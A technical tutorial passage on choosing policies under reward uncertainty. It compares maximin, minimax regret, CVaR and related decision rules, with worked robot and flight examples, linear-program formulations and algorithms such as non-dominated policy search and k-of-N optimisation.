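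An observation can also be informative without identifying the goal for certain. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers an agent that infers which of two goals a person has from the person's action. If every action that is optimal for the true goal is also optimal for the other one, the agent cannot become certain of the true goal from one action, even if the person is perfectly rational. Suppose someone picks up a mug. If they want coffee, only a mug will do, but if they want water, a mug and a glass are equally good. Seeing them pick up the mug therefore changes even odds to 2 to 1 in favour of coffee. If a mug were the only good choice for both drinks, the odds would stay even.

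The extreme case is a training environment that contains no lava. Suppose crossing a lava cell reduces the reward by 100 if lava is dangerous and by nothing if it is harmless. If the designer gives danger a probability of 50 percent, the robot will cross a lava cell only to gain more than 50. At 1 percent, it will cross for any gain above 1. If lava is dangerous, the robot with the 1 percent prior will keep taking small shortcuts and losing 100 on each lava cell, because driving on dirt and grass gives it no evidence about lava.

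## Choose a decision rule

A planner without a trusted prior over its candidate rewards needs another rule for comparing policies. Different rules can lead to different policies, even in a tiny problem.

Suppose a delivery robot finds an unfamiliar surface between it and its destination. It can cross the surface, take a detour, or wait. It can predict the outcome of each action, but it has three candidate reward functions. Under A, the surface is harmless. Under B, the robot must not cross it. Under C, any movement is unwelcome, perhaps because someone is asleep nearby.

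| Policy | A: surface harmless | B: surface must not be crossed | C: any movement unwelcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −20 | −5 |
| Detour | 6 | 6 | −5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each policy is best under exactly one candidate. If the designer also has a prior, let it be 0.90 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.02 for C.

### Maximin, minimax regret and CVaR

Maximin scores a policy by its lowest return over the candidates and chooses the policy with the highest score:

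$$\pi_{\text{maximin}} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_i R(\pi, r_i)$$

The lowest returns are −20 for crossing, −5 for the detour and 0 for waiting, so the robot waits. Maximin needs only the list of candidates, and its score is a guaranteed minimum, so the robot gets at least 0 whichever candidate is correct.

Minimax regret compares each return with the best return possible under the same candidate. It chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest:

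$$\pi_{\text{regret}} \in \arg\min_{\pi}\, \max_i \left[\max_{\pi'} R(\pi', r_i) - R(\pi, r_i)\right]$$

The best returns are 10 under A, 6 under B and 0 under C, which gives these regrets:

| Policy | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0 | 26 | 5 | 26 |
| Detour | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

The robot takes the detour. This rule doesn't need probabilities either. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* points out that it requires a set that adequately covers the possibilities.

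Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)*, describe both rules as games against the environment. The planner picks a policy, and the environment then picks the reward function that minimises the policy's return under one rule, or maximises its regret under the other.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, does need a prior. It scores a policy by its average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the distribution. If candidate $r_i$ has probability $p_i$, one way to write it is

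$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(\pi) = \min_{q} \sum_i q_i R(\pi, r_i), \qquad \sum_i q_i = 1,\quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{\alpha}$$

The minimum shifts probability towards the candidates under which the policy does badly, but it can't multiply any candidate's probability by more than $1/\alpha$. For the worst 10 percent, the limit is a factor of ten. Crossing does worst under B and C, whose weights rise to 0.8 and 0.2, so its CVaR is $0.8 \times (-20) + 0.2 \times (-5) = -17$. The detour does badly only under C, so its CVaR is $0.2 \times (-5) + 0.8 \times 6 = 3.8$. (These are averages over candidate rewards, not over luck in the transitions.)

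| Rule | Cross | Detour | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (lowest return) | −20 | −5 | 0 | Wait |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 26 | 5 | 10 | Detour |
| CVaR (worst 10 percent) | −17 | 3.8 | 0 | Detour |
| Expected return | 7.3 | 5.78 | 0 | Cross |

Minimax regret and CVaR both select the detour here, but for different reasons. Minimax regret selects it because its loss under C is small compared with what the other policies lose under other candidate rewards. CVaR selects it partly because C is improbable.

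CVaR equals the expected return at $\alpha = 1$ and the lowest return when $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest probability in the prior. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore matters as much as the choice of rule. In this example, the robot waits if $\alpha$ is below about 3.7 percent, takes the detour if $\alpha$ is between that and 62 percent, and crosses if $\alpha$ is higher.

Adding or removing a single candidate can also change the decision. Under maximin, the robot waits when C is on the list. Without C, the detour returns 6 whichever candidate is correct, so the robot takes the detour. Removing C barely changes the expected returns, which become about 7.6 for crossing and 6 for the detour, so a robot that maximizes expected return still crosses. The minimax regret decision is also the same with and without C, although an extra candidate can change it in other problems.

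### The zero point and the scale

The robot's task does not determine the numbers under C. Adding 6 to all three returns under C gives 1, 1 and 6, and tripling the original returns gives −15, −15 and 0. An owner with any of these reward functions would want the robot to stay put.

| Version of C | Cross | Detour | Wait | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −5 | −5 | 0 | Wait | Detour |
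| Plus 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Detour | Detour |
| Times 3 | −15 | −15 | 0 | Wait | Wait |

Regret is the difference between two returns under the same candidate, so adding a constant to that candidate's returns can't affect it. The constant does affect maximin, which compares returns under different candidates. After the addition, the detour's lowest return is 1, while waiting still returns 0 under A and B.

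Multiplying a candidate's returns multiplies its regrets too. Tripling C raises the detour's largest regret from 5 to 15, which is more than waiting's largest regret of 10. Maximin can also be sensitive to scale, though it isn't in this example. For Alice's four flights, maximin chooses flight B, whose lowest score is −47. If the assistant halves all the scores under the weights (−9, −1), maximin chooses flight C instead.

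The choice that maximizes expected return depends on the scale of the candidate rewards but not on their zero points, while the choice that maximizes CVaR depends on both. With $\alpha$ at 2 percent, adding 6 to C changes the CVaR choice from waiting to the detour.

Maximin depends on the zero point of each candidate reward function. This matters most when the candidates are inferred from observed behaviour, which doesn't determine the zero point because potential shaping can shift it without changing which behaviour is optimal. Minimax regret has the advantage of depending only on the scale, but behaviour often doesn't determine that either.

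### Why no normalisation is neutral

One remedy is to make returns comparable across candidates before applying the rule, for example by subtracting the best possible return under each candidate. Each return then becomes minus a regret, and maximin becomes minimax regret.

The zero point could instead be the return of some familiar policy, so that every candidate gives that policy a return of 0. Another policy can then beat it under maximin only by doing better under every candidate. In the delivery table, none of the three policies (waiting, taking the detour and crossing) does better than another under every candidate, so maximin picks whichever one sets the zero point. Such a strong preference for the familiar policy makes sense if it really is the safe default.

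A designer could also fix the scale by setting the worst return under each candidate to 0 and the best to 1. Maximin and minimax regret then always agree, because the regret is 1 minus the return. But neither rule can choose between the delivery robot's three policies. Each policy is the worst, or tied for the worst, under at least one candidate, so all three have a worst-case return of 0.

This normalisation also makes maximin depend on which policies are available. Suppose the robot can also race across the surface, with returns of 8, −20 and −50. Racing is never better than crossing at normal speed, but it increases the range of returns under C from 5 to 50. The detour now scores 0.9 under C, so its lowest score is 0.6, under A, and maximin selects it.

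A more promising approach is to anchor the candidates to something that has the same value under all of them, such as money, but the outcome can depend on the choice of anchor. Alice's flight assistant could rescale its two candidates so that a dollar counts as −1 under both, or so that an hour does.

| What the assistant holds fixed | Weights on dollars and hours | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
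| The sum of the two weights | (−1, −9) and (−9, −1) | Flight B | Flight B |
| The value of a dollar | (−1, −9) and (−1, −1/9) | Flight D | Flight C |
| The value of an hour | (−1/9, −1) and (−9, −1) | Flight A | Flight B |

All three rows describe the same two sets of preferences, but every flight on the list comes out best somewhere in the table. The largest losses come from long flights when measured in dollars, because an hour is worth 9 dollars under one candidate, and from expensive flights when measured in hours.

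The scale expresses how much a loss under one candidate matters compared with a loss under another. Neither candidate contains that information, since each only describes what Alice wants if it is correct. Someone has to judge this, preferably by asking which is more likely to mean the same to Alice in both cases, a dollar or an hour. Anyone who writes down the reward functions using convenient numbers is making the same judgement without noticing.

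### The axioms behind maximin

One way to defend a decision rule is to derive it from axioms, which are general principles that sensible choices should obey. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) is an early axiomatic study of rules for choosing without probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986) gives the best-known argument for a version of maximin.

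In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg proposed an experiment with two urns. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B holds 100 red and black balls, but people aren't told how many there are of each. They can win 100 dollars by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns, and they tend to prefer urn A whichever colour they bet on. No single probability for urn B explains this, because red and black would both need a probability below 1/2. A set of probabilities can explain the preference if people judge each bet by its lowest expected value. If the chance of red in urn B could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the lowest expected value of a bet on either colour is 30 dollars, compared with 50 for urn A.

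Some of their axioms are standard. Preferences must be complete, transitive and free of sudden jumps, and an option that is at least as good in every case must be at least as good overall. The two axioms that matter most here concern mixtures of options, such as a coin toss between two options.

The first, uncertainty aversion, requires an agent that is indifferent between two options to consider a mixture of them at least as good. Suppose a cleaning robot has time for one room, and its owner wants either the bedroom or the attic cleaned but not both. Cleaning either room returns 1 under one candidate reward function and 0 under the other. Tossing a coin to choose the room gives an expected return of 1/2 under both, so a maximin robot prefers to hedge by tossing the coin.

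The other axiom, certainty-independence, says that mixing two options with the same third option must not change which is better, provided the third option is equally good in every case and so can't hedge against anything. Standard expected-utility theory applies this to every third option, which rules out hedging. The cleaning robot violates that stricter requirement because it is indifferent between the bedroom and the attic, but if a coin toss already sends it to the attic half the time, it would rather spend the other half in the bedroom.

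Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences satisfy their axioms exactly when the agent ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors. For candidate rewards, with $\mathcal P$ as the set of priors, the rule is

$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{p \in \mathcal P}\, \sum_i p_i R(\pi, r_i)$$

The axioms don't single out plain maximin, because $\mathcal P$ can be anything from a single prior, as in Bayesian planning, to every prior over the candidates, as in maximin. CVaR also fits, with $\mathcal P$ containing the priors that raise no candidate's probability by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. The axioms therefore allow every rule in the delivery example except minimax regret, and they don't determine how large $\mathcal P$ should be.

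The theorem also assumes that the same utility function over outcomes applies in every state of the world. When the reward is uncertain, the agent doesn't know the utility function. One can still apply the theorem by treating the return as the outcome, but this assumes that a return of 6 under A is worth as much as a return of 6 under B.

*Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) shows how much depends on this kind of comparison. In its example, one option pays 0 in the first state and 20 in the second, and another pays 1 and 10. Maximin picks the second option. Suppose the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1 in the first state, and 10, 20 and 25 in the second. The worst case is then always in the first state, so the second state never affects the choice under maximin. A rule that ignores the first state whenever there is a state with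 higher payoffs also satisfies all of Milnor's axioms, and it picks the first option.

The symmetry axiom, under which the labels of the states don't matter, fails to exclude this odd rule because it has no effect when no payoff can occur in both states. Puppe and Schlag prove that if the ranges of possible payoffs overlap, the axioms single out maximin again, and a corresponding set of axioms singles out minimax regret. Minimax regret needs the overlap even though it only uses payoff differences within a state. In the delivery table, returns run from 0 to 10 under A and from −5 to 0 under C. These ranges meet only at 0, which is not enough, so if no other returns were possible, the axioms would not single out either rule.

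### Should an improbable candidate decide?

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) attacks maximin for ignoring probabilities. He criticises the philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin to work out which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their place in it.

In Harsanyi's example, someone in New York must choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of choosing the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin recommends the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is. Harsanyi also says that a person who followed maximin could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. He considers it "extremely irrational" to let a very unlikely event determine a choice regardless of its probability.

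In the delivery table, C is the unlikely case, like the plane crash, because someone who wanted no movement at all probably wouldn't have sent a robot to deliver a parcel. Maximin makes the robot wait even if the probability of C is one in a million, but waiting is better than the detour on average only if that probability is above 6/11.

Minimax regret has the same weakness of ignoring how probable each candidate is. The 26 points of regret from crossing come from B alone, and they would count in full even if B had a probability of one in a billion.

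People know roughly how often planes crash, but a designer may have no basis for saying that C has a probability of 2 percent. Harsanyi still favours the Bayesian approach, on which a rational person maximises expected utility even under such uncertainty. Halpern and Leung's *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* gives an example of what can go wrong. A robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes has fallen down stairs that were either ten or fifteen feet high. The shorter fall breaks one cupcake, which the client will tolerate, but the longer one breaks ten, which is too many.

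| Action | One broken cupcake | Ten broken cupcakes |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| Go back for new cupcakes | 0 | 0 |
| Open the box and check | 5,001 | −4,999 |

If the robot considers the two heights equally likely, checking has the highest expected utility. At 51 percent for the shorter fall, continuing is best, and at 51 percent for the longer one, going back is best. If the robot has no idea how high the stairs were, a difference of one percentage point seems a poor reason to choose any of these. (The numbers are finely balanced, though, and the three expected utilities differ by at most 200 in all of these cases.)

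With equal probabilities, the choice of plan also depends on how the designer writes the list. When A, B and C have equal weights, the detour has the highest average return, at about 2.3. If the designer lists C three times, as "someone is asleep", "the floor is wet" and "a tour is coming through", the detour's average falls to −0.6, and the robot waits. Duplicating a candidate doesn't change the choice under maximin or minimax regret.

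A designer can also answer Harsanyi's objection without a complete prior. Suppose the designer will say only that the probability of C is at most 5 percent. The lowest expected return over all priors that fit this statement is 5.45 for the detour, 0 for waiting and −20 for crossing, so the robot takes the detour. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with a moderately large set of priors. Any upper limit below 6/11 on the probability of C leads to the same choice.

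CVaR also limits the influence of improbable candidates. As the probability of C approaches zero, so does its effect on the score. The drawback is that CVaR relies on the prior. If the designer had given B a probability of 0.1 percent instead of 8 percent, and added the difference to A, the CVaR would be 6.7 for crossing and 3.8 for the detour, so the robot would cross.

This suggests choosing $\alpha$ according to how wrong the prior could be. An $\alpha$ of 10 percent protects against a prior that understates any candidate's probability by up to a factor of ten, but the designer in this example was wrong by a factor of eighty. Someone who thinks their probabilities could be that wrong would need a much smaller $\alpha$, which would make the rule close to maximin.

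Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only where it does about as well as maximising expected utility. Where the two differ substantially, he thinks maximising expected utility is always the reasonable choice. His view is convincing for the flight to Chicago, but less so for a robot whose designer has guessed a 1 percent chance that lava is dangerous, because the expected utility is then only as reliable as that guess.

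### Regret depends on the other options

Minimax regret avoids maximin's tendency to focus on a case where the agent's choice makes little difference. Puppe and Schlag give the example of a firm that must set a price of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 without knowing its rival's. Each unit costs 1 to make, and the single customer will pay up to 4. If the rival charges 0, any price from 1 to 4 earns nothing, so maximin treats these prices as equally good. Minimax regret picks 3, which earns at most 0.5 less than the best price, whatever the rival charges.

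Ahmed and colleagues say that maximin policies are overly conservative and minimax regret policies are not. This is often true, but it depends on the units of the candidate reward functions. If the returns under C are tripled, the delivery robot waits under minimax regret as well as under maximin.

The main objection is that regret depends on which policies are available, including ones the agent will never choose. Suppose the delivery robot can also switch itself off. Switching off returns 6 under C, because the sleeper likes the quiet, but −10 under A and B, because someone has to come and restart the robot. The best return under C is now 6 instead of 0, and the largest regrets become 26 for crossing, 11 for the detour, 10 for waiting and 20 for switching off. The robot now waits instead of taking the detour, even though the returns of those two policies haven't changed and it doesn't switch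 itself off.

Halpern and Leung show the same effect with the cupcakes. Among the original actions, checking has the smallest maximum regret, at 4,999. They then add an action with twice the gains and losses of continuing. This raises the maximum regret of checking to 14,999, while that of continuing stays at 10,000. The robot now continues without checking, even though it doesn't take the new action.

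Minimax regret is meant to measure the agent against what was possible, so it isn't strange that adding a policy can change the choice. This effect is also limited, because minimax regret satisfies an axiom, listed by Halpern and Leung, under which adding a policy makes no difference unless it is strictly the best one in at least one case. Adding the option of racing across the surface could therefore never affect the robot's choice, whereas adding the option of switching off could, because it was the best policy under C.

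In an MDP, the environment determines which policies are available, so nobody can add an irrelevant one without changing the environment. If people do change it later, the choice of policy can still be affected. For example, after a builder installs a lift, a robot may switch from one route to another even though neither uses the lift.

*Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) treats this dependence on the available policies as a sign of ambiguity, which is uncertainty that no single prior captures. An agent with one prior ranks policies the same way by expected regret as by expected return, so adding new policies never changes how it ranks the old ones.

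Maximin avoids this problem, but as the cleaning robot example showed, mixing each of two policies with the same third policy can change which of the two ranks higher under maximin.

| Rule | Can a new policy change the ranking of the others? | Can mixing in the same third policy change the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | No | No |
| Maximin | No | Yes |
| CVaR | No | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Yes | No |

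A rule that uses no probabilities and satisfies the basic axioms can't have "no" in both columns. Puppe and Schlag show that, when payoffs overlap, maximin is the only rule that satisfies those axioms, ignores new options and obeys certainty-independence. A rule with "no" in both columns would meet all these conditions, so it would have to be maximin, but maximin doesn't have "no" in both columns.

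Halpern and Leung propose a compromise between minimax regret and expected return. For a list of candidate rewards, it amounts to giving each candidate a weight between 0 and 1, with at least one weight equal to 1, and multiplying the candidate's regrets by its weight before taking the largest. If the delivery robot gives A a weight of 1 and the other candidates 0.5 each, the largest weighted regret is 13 for crossing, 4 for the detour and 10 for waiting, so it takes the detour. If the weights on B and C are 0.1 instead, the largest weighted regret for crossing falls to 2.6, and the robot crosses.

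Weighting a candidate has the same effect on regret as rescaling its returns, so multiplying C by 3 triples its weight. A designer who applies ordinary minimax regret to the returns as they stand has also chosen weights.

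## Compute the robust policy

The delivery robot had only three policies, so a small table was enough to compare them. A problem with 100 states and 5 actions has about $8 \times 10^{69}$ deterministic policies and infinitely many randomised ones. If the candidate rewards form a finite list, the planner can search over occupancy measures instead of listing every policy. Both maximin and minimax regret then become linear programs, which have a linear objective and linear constraints. Standard software solves these quickly.

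### Linear programs over occupancy measures

The unknowns are the entries $\mu(s,a)$ of the occupancy measure. They can't be negative, and they must satisfy one flow constraint for every state $s'$:

$$\sum_a \mu(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a)$$

The discounted time in $s'$ equals the chance of starting there plus the discounted inflow. Suppose a robot starts in a hall, leaves for the kitchen with probability 1/2 at each step, and then stays in the kitchen. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its discounted time $h$ in the hall satisfies $h = 1 + 0.9 \times h/2$, so $h$ is about 1.82. It spends the other 8.18 of the total of 10 in the kitchen.

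For $K$ candidate rewards, Grand-Clément gives the maximin program:

$$\max_{\mu \ge 0,\; t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad t \le \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)\ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,K, \quad\text{and the flow constraints}$$

The number $t$ can't exceed any of the $K$ returns, so its highest possible value is the best worst-case return.

Minimax regret takes one more step. The planner first solves an ordinary planning problem for each candidate to get the best achievable return, $V_i^* = \max_\pi R(\pi, r_i)$. It then solves

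$$\min_{\mu \ge 0,\; \delta}\; \delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta \ge V_i^* - \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)\ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,K, \quad\text{and the flow constraints}$$

With 100 states, 5 actions and 3 candidates, each program has 501 unknowns and 103 constraints besides $\mu \ge 0$. Optimizing CVaR over a finite list of candidates is also a linear program, with one extra unknown for each candidate.

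The solution is an occupancy measure, and the policy follows by division:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_b \mu(s,b)}$$

If the solution gives 0.91 to leaving the hall and 0.91 to staying, the robot leaves with probability 1/2. In a state that the policy never reaches, the denominator is zero and any action will do. (A designer who doubts the model of the dynamics should still choose something sensible there.)

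### Why the best policy may have to randomise

With a single reward function, some corner of the occupancy polytope is always optimal, and corners correspond to deterministic policies. When a policy must have good returns under several candidate reward functions at once, the best point can lie between corners, so the best policy may be randomized.

For example, under the two candidate reward functions for Alice's flight assistant, flight B scores −47 and −23 and flight C scores −24 and −56, so B is the maximin choice among single flights. If the assistant books B with probability 4/7 and C with probability 3/7, its expected score is about −37.1 under both candidates.

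No other way of booking can guarantee more. If the first candidate has probability 33/56, B and C both have an expected score of −37.1, and A and D have lower ones. A policy that guaranteed more than −37.1 under both candidates would also average more than −37.1 under this prior, which is impossible. This is the least favourable prior, the one that makes the best achievable expected score as low as possible. Grand-Clément proves that the best guaranteed score always equals the best expected score under the least favourable prior when the set of rewards is convex and compact (closed and bounded).

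The delivery robot can also reduce its largest regret by randomising. In the linear program's solution, the robot crosses with probability 0.13, takes the detour with probability 0.73 and waits with probability 0.14. Its largest regret is then 4.3, compared with 5 if it always takes the detour.

A drawback of randomising is that the 4.3 is only an average over the robot's random choice. If B is correct, the robot still crosses the forbidden surface on 13 percent of its trips, with a regret of 26 each time. That may be acceptable for a robot that makes hundreds of small deliveries, but not for one that makes a single important trip. Grand-Clément also mentions that randomised policies can be hard to explain to the people who use them, for instance when the actions are medical treatments.

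The policy needs little randomness. A linear program has an optimal solution with no more non-zero unknowns than constraints, so with $K$ candidates the policy needs at most $K-1$ more actions than a deterministic policy would use in the same states. With three candidates, it randomises in at most two states.

Requiring a deterministic policy can make the problem much harder. Suppose a robot goes left or right at each of several steps and reaches the next step either way. At step $j$, going left gives a reward of $w_j$ under one candidate and nothing under the other, and going right does the reverse. Without discounting, the best deterministic maximin policy splits the numbers $w_j$ into two groups with totals as equal as possible. This is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. A robot that tosses a fair coin at each step guarantees an expected reward of half the total without any search.

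### When mixtures of candidates matter

The convex hull of a list of candidates contains the candidates and all their weighted averages. A guarantee over the list also holds for these averages, so maximin gives the same result for the list and its hull, and the same linear program solves both problems.

The same is true of minimax regret. The best achievable return, $\max_\pi R(\pi, r)$, is convex in $r$ because it is a maximum of linear functions of $r$. Regret is this return minus the policy's own return, which is linear in $r$, so regret is also convex. A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner.

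This equivalence depends on the agent not seeing its rewards. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state, two actions and two candidates. Under one candidate, action 1 has reward 1 and action 2 has reward 0, and under the other these rewards are swapped. If the agent doesn't see its rewards, the best expected return it can guarantee is 5 when $\gamma = 0.9$, by choosing an action at random at every step. If it does see them, it can choose at random once, learn which candidate is correct, and collect 1 at every later step, for an expected return of 9.5. But the hull also contains the average candidate, which gives both actions a reward of 1/2. Every policy has a return of 5 under that candidate, so planning against the whole hull lowers the guarantee to 5 even when the agent sees its rewards.

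### One worst case for the whole trajectory, or a new one at each step

The linear programs use one worst candidate for the whole trajectory. A planner could instead use the worst candidate at each step separately, which can lead to a different decision.

Suppose a robot can either stop immediately for a reward of 0 or do a job in two steps. The steps have rewards of +5 and −3 under one candidate reward function, and −3 and +5 under the other. Rewards are not discounted.

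| Plan | First candidate | Second candidate | Fixed worst case | Stepwise worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do one step, then stop | 5 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Do both steps | 2 | 2 | 2 | −6 |

Finishing the job is worth 2 under every candidate reward function, so a planner that assumes the same worst-case candidate throughout finishes it. A planner that picks the worst candidate separately at each step counts −3 for each of the two steps, calculates a total of −6, and stops immediately.

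Stepwise planning is easy to compute. Because the entries of $\mu$ are never negative, the worst choice at each state-action pair is simply the candidate with the lowest reward there. The total is

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,\min_i r_i(s,a) \;\le\; \min_i \sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)$$

The left side is an ordinary return with the reward function $r_{\min}(s,a) = \min_i r_i(s,a)$. The planner can therefore use the usual Bellman recursion, which works backwards from the values of later states:

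$$V(s) = \max_a\left[r_{\min}(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V(s')\right]$$

This problem always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. The inequality also shows that the stepwise score is a valid guarantee, though it can be very low.

The recursion fails when the worst-case candidate is fixed throughout. After the first step, continuing gives a reward of −3 or +5, so its worst case is −3 and stopping looks better. Doing only the first step also has a worst case of −3, so the planner never starts. It misses the plan of doing both steps, which is worth 2, because the two losses occur under different candidates.

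For the recursion to work again, the planner has to track the total so far under every candidate. After one step these totals are 5 and −3. Stopping leaves a worst case of −3, while continuing brings both totals to 2. However, with ten candidates the planner would have to track ten totals alongside the state, which can make the problem very large. Working with occupancy measures avoids the need to track these totals.

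The best action in a state can also depend on where else the agent might have started. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, and only the immediate reward counts. Each candidate reward function corresponds to a number $t$ from 0 to 1. In the first state, the agent's best action has reward $1-t$. In the second, the agent chooses between a safe action with reward 0 and a risky one with reward $2t-1$. If it always starts in the second state, it should choose the safe action, since the risky one could have reward −1. But if it is equally likely to start in either state, it should choose the risky action half the time. The risky action's reward is highest when the first state's is lowest, so this mix makes the expected reward 1/4 for every $t$.

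A fixed worst case fits reward uncertainty better, because the intended reward is usually one function that doesn't change during the task. No single candidate gives −6 for the two-step job. Assuming the worst at every step makes more sense if different people with different wishes take turns directing the robot. The risk-averse planner in the Lavaland experiments also took its worst case step by step, so some of its caution may have come from a combination of lava penalties that no single sampled reward contained.

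### Sets given by constraints

Evidence about rewards often comes as inequalities, such as "this reward is between 2 and 5" or "she prefers B to A", rather than as a convenient list of candidates. These inequalities define a polytope, which can have too many corners for the planner to list. If a problem has 100 state-action pairs and each reward has an independent interval, the polytope has $2^{100}$ corners, or about $10^{30}$.

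Computing the maximin policy remains tractable. With independent intervals, the worst case for every policy is the lower end of each interval, so the planner solves an ordinary MDP with those rewards. For a general polytope, finding the worst reward for a given policy is a linear program. The planner can replace this program with its dual, an equivalent maximization problem, and solve one larger linear program for both the policy and the worst case.

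Minimax regret is harder because the worst reward depends on which policy the chosen one is compared with. With independent intervals and one fixed alternative policy, the worst reward is high wherever the alternative spends more time than the chosen policy and low wherever it spends less. But the planner doesn't know in advance which alternative gives the largest regret. Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, studied regret as the gap between a strategy chosen before the rewards are known and the best one chosen afterwards. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, report that Xu and Mannor proved that minimising the worst gap is NP-hard.

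One way to solve smaller problems is constraint generation, which adds corners only when they turn out to matter:

1. Solve the minimax regret program for a few rewards from the set. This gives a policy and a provisional largest regret.
2. Search the whole set for the reward under which this policy has the largest regret.
3. If that regret is no larger than the provisional one, the policy is optimal. Otherwise, add the new reward and start again.

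The provisional regret is never above the true minimax regret, and the regret found in the second step is never below it. If the planner stops early, the gap between the two is therefore the most by which its policy can fall short of optimal. The search in the second step is the difficult part. In their earlier work on queries, Regan and Boutilier did this search with a mixed-integer program (a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers), which took most of the computing time.

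### Searching only the non-dominated policies

The 2010 method makes the search easier by first computing every policy that is optimal for at least one reward in the set, which Regan and Boutilier call the non-dominated policies. Regret compares a policy with the best one for some reward, so the alternative that causes the largest regret must be non-dominated. The search then solves one small linear program for each non-dominated policy.

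On random problems with 3 to 7 states and 5 actions, this was about ten times as fast as the mixed-integer version. Xu and Mannor's own method, a single linear program that includes all the non-dominated policies, took more than 100 seconds when there were more than 1,000 such policies.

To find these policies, Regan and Boutilier adapted an algorithm from planning with hidden states. It takes a policy already on the list, changes one action in one state, and looks for a reward under which the changed policy would beat every policy on the list. If it finds one, it adds the best policy for that reward. The list is complete when no such reward exists for any single change to any policy on it.

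The number of non-dominated policies depends much more on the reward than on the number of states. When the reward depended on two binary features, the average number rose only from 3.5 to 11.3 as the number of states went from 4 to 64. With 64 states and more features in the reward, it rose much faster:

| Binary features in the reward | Average number of non-dominated policies | Average time to find them |
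|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 seconds |
| 2 | 10 | 4.6 seconds |
| 3 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

These computing times are from 2010. A modern machine would be faster, but the times would grow just as steeply. A designer can therefore save a lot of computation by describing the reward with a few features, as long as they include what matters.

An incomplete list of policies is often good enough. If, for every reward in the set, the best policy on the list is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return, the computed policy's largest regret is within $2\varepsilon$ of the minimum. In tests with 256 states and three features, about 500 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 2 percent. Finding them took under two hours, but the planner could then compute minimax regret in under 0.4 seconds.

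The 2010 algorithm did not give a value for $\varepsilon$ while it was running. Regan and Boutilier's 2011 follow-up, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, solved this by dividing the set of rewards into regions according to which policy on the list is best. The error within a region is convex, so it is largest at a corner. The algorithm checks the corners, so it always has a bound on the error, and then adds the best policy for the corner with the largest error. In tests with 128 states, the error fell below 1 percent of its initial value after 500 policies.

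They also tried the method on a realistic problem, guiding a person with dementia through a task such as washing their hands. The system can wait, give a more or less intrusive prompt, or call a caregiver. The problem has 3,012 state-action pairs and 12 reward parameters, which a caregiver has to supply by answering yes-or-no questions. To compute regret in at most a second, the planner could keep fewer than 5 percent of the non-dominated policies.

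Each answer rules out some rewards, so some policies are no longer optimal for any remaining reward. In simulations, the planner used ten seconds between questions to drop these policies and add more useful ones. It found the optimal policy after about 60 questions. With a fixed list of policies, the bound on regret stopped falling at about 18 percent of its initial value.

### Training on the worst k of N samples

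Constraints and corners are no help if the candidate rewards are neural networks. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, use an algorithm that only needs to draw samples from a distribution over rewards. Each round of this method, k-of-N optimisation, has four steps:

1. Draw $N$ reward functions.
2. Compute the current policy's return under each, and keep the $k$ reward functions with the lowest returns.
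3. Average these $k$ functions. For each action in each state, work out how much better it would have done than the current policy under that average, and add this to a running total.
4. Choose each action from now on with a probability proportional to its running total, ignoring negative totals.

When $k = N$, this optimises the average reward. A smaller $k/N$ makes the policy more cautious. The score approximates CVaR at the level $k/N$, and the approximation improves as $N$ grows. For the delivery robot, crossing scores about −8.3 and the detour about 4.0 under 1-of-10, whereas their CVaR scores for the worst 10 percent were −17 and 3.8. Crossing scores higher under 1-of-10 because a sample of ten often contains no draw of B.

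Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that the best policy found after $T$ rounds is, with high probability, close to optimal for the k-of-N score, with an error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The proof assumes that only the reward is uncertain. It covers tasks that never end, while earlier work on the algorithm covered only tasks with a fixed number of steps.

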